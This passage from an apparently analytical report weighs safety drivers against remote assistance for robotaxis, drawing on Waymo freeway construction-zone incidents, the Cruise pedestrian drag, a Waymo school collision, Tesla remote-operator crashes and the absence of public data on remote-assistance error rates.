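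A passenger told CBS News that a Waymo sped up despite construction signs, lights and police in the distance, according to The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*. This account suggests that a safety driver who noticed the same things would sometimes have had time to slow the car.

Remote supervision could have an advantage over safety drivers in cases like these. Five cars made the same mistake on one day and seven on another. Each safety driver would have had to catch the error separately, whereas control centre staff who learned of the first entry could have kept the whole fleet off that stretch of road. They would have needed a report from a passenger, the police or a road agency if the ADS hadn't detected a problem. The dates alone don't show whether Waymo had time to act.

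The DMV acted in November because earlier fixes had not stopped the problem. Its spokesman, Jonathan Groveman, told KQED in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* that the new incidents happened after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the 18 May incidents. The department called Waymo's driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo replied that there had been no injuries or collisions, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026).

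Waymo's low crash rate is compatible with the DMV's finding because the two concern different roads and different kinds of evidence. The DMV didn't need to wait for a car to hit a worker before making its finding. But Waymo hasn't published a rate of construction-zone entries per freeway mile, and there is no matching figure for human drivers, who also sometimes drive into closed lanes.

Highway Patrol officers were running a traffic break on Interstate 280, in which police cars hold back the traffic behind them. Potter reports that video showed an officer swerving in front of a Waymo to make it slow down. A safety driver would almost certainly have recognised the police cars and stayed behind them, but a remote assistant would first have had to know about the traffic break.

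The DMV announced its order on 17 November, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). By then Waymo had also stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, though it is unclear whether any of that testing is in California.

For the DMV to lift the restriction, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. This condition concerns the ADS, and news accounts of the order mention no requirement for remote staff to watch the cars. The DMV has set no date for a decision.

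### When a driverless car hits a pedestrian

In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a woman just after another vehicle had struck her. According to the DMV's suspension order, the robotaxi stopped, then tried to pull over while she was underneath it, moving about 20 feet and reaching 7 mph. According to the California State Assembly hearing paper, Cruise lost its permits for driverless testing and public service.

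A person on board might not have prevented the first impact, because the other vehicle knocked the woman into the robotaxi's path with little warning. But that person would probably have seen her fall, felt the impact and kept the car still. The ADS needed to detect the woman under the car, but it responded as if pulling over was safe.

Remote assistance was poorly suited to preventing the second movement. At 7 mph a car covers 20 feet in about two seconds, and starting and stopping would add a few more. In the DLR experiment, qualified people took six or seven seconds just to accept a request. An assistant who first learned of the crash from an alert would have had little chance to understand the scene and stop the car in time, unless the ADS had waited for permission to move.

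NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes a Waymo that hit a nine-year-old student in Santa Monica in January 2026. She had got out of a car in a queue outside a school and crossed quickly between two stopped vehicles. The Waymo, travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, braked but hit her, then stopped in its lane almost immediately and waited. The remote agent's reported actions, including directing the Waymo to the kerb, all came after the impact.

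A safety driver probably couldn't have done much better at that moment. At 17 mph, a car covers about 25 feet in the second a person might need to start braking, and the ADS was already braking before the impact. A cautious driver might have passed the queue more slowly, but safety drivers are there to correct mistakes, and 17 mph in a 25 mph zone may not have looked like one. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

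### Tesla's crashes with and without monitors

Tesla could provide a useful comparison because it ran robotaxis in Austin first with monitors on board and then without them. It reported 14 crashes in about the first eight months, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). EVwire lists 17 between July 2025 and March 2026, with an average speed of 5.9 mph and no major injuries. Monitors were aboard in most of those 17.

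Tesla withheld its descriptions of these crashes as confidential for months. After it released them, Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* judged that the ADS was not at fault in most cases. In several, another road user hit a stationary Tesla, a collision that neither a monitor nor a remote operator could easily have prevented.

No public figures appear to split both the crashes and the miles in Austin by whether a monitor was aboard, so nobody outside Tesla can compare the crash rates with and without one. Even with those figures, the comparison would be difficult because Tesla removed monitors gradually and changed its software along the way. The cars without monitors probably had newer software and may have driven on easier routes.

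The reports show more about remote driving. In July 2025, a monitor in Austin asked for help, and a remote operator took control, accelerated to 8 mph and drove over a kerb into a metal fence. In January 2026, an operator drove another car into a construction barricade at 9 mph, according to ArenaEV. In May, a Tesla in Houston hit a tree stump while an operator was helping it out of a dead-end street. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) reports that the Houston crash was the first of the three that Tesla formally classified as remote operation.

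Two of the 17 Austin crashes therefore happened while a remote operator was driving, although Tesla describes remote driving as a last resort. If operators drove 1% of the fleet's miles (an invented figure), the crash rate per mile would have been about 13 times as high under remote driving as otherwise. The true share may be much smaller, which would make the difference larger. Some of the difference would come from harder driving situations, because operators take over when a car is stuck in an awkward place.

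All three cars hit fixed objects at low speed. This fits the laboratory evidence that people judge distances poorly on a screen, though the reports don't establish why the operators failed to stop. Someone in the driver's seat would have had a better chance of seeing the fence, the barricade and the stump. Tesla's 10 mph limit probably kept the damage small.

The Austin cases also show that a person aboard doesn't guarantee a correction. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that a safety monitor was behind the wheel in both. At 8 mph, a person who needed one second to react could have stopped within about 14 feet. The monitor may have had less warning than that. Two people who can both stop a car may also each leave it to the other, and the monitor may have assumed that the remote operator could see the fence.

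The Houston crash raises doubts about Tesla's claim in July of 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents". Tesla's Houston service opened in April with nobody in the front seats, so this trip probably had no monitor on board. Either Tesla excluded miles driven by remote operators, or it did not count hitting a tree stump as a notable incident.

### Why outsiders can't calculate an error rate

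Because all seven companies refused to tell the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey how often their remote staff help, outsiders can't calculate how often remote assistants make mistakes. The number of harmful answers per million miles is:

requests answered per million miles × share answered wrongly × share of wrong answers the ADS acts on

None of these terms is public. Investigators have identified at least one wrong answer that a car acted on, in the Austin school bus case, but it is hard to estimate the rate from one known error. Waymo's staffing figures don't narrow the estimate much. If each request took 30 seconds, 70 agents could answer at most about 1.4 million a week. One harmful mistake a week would be less than one in a million answers at that volume, but one in 14,000 if the agents answered only 14,000 requests a week.

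Companies may reasonably fear that the public would treat every request as a failure. Waymo also reasonably objects that the ADS resolves most requests before an agent answers, but it could report only the requests that agents answered. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Nusca that companies could earn more trust by being open about the technology's limits.

A request count alone is not enough to judge safety. Requests per mile can fall because the ADS interprets more scenes correctly, which makes the service safer, or because it continues when it should have asked for help, which may make the service more dangerous.

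To tell these apart, a company would also have to look for situations in which its vehicles should have requested help but didn't. Reviewers could watch a random sample of trips in which the ADS sent no requests and count the situations it misread. The sample would have to be large, because such mistakes are rare, and it would need to include freeway construction zones.
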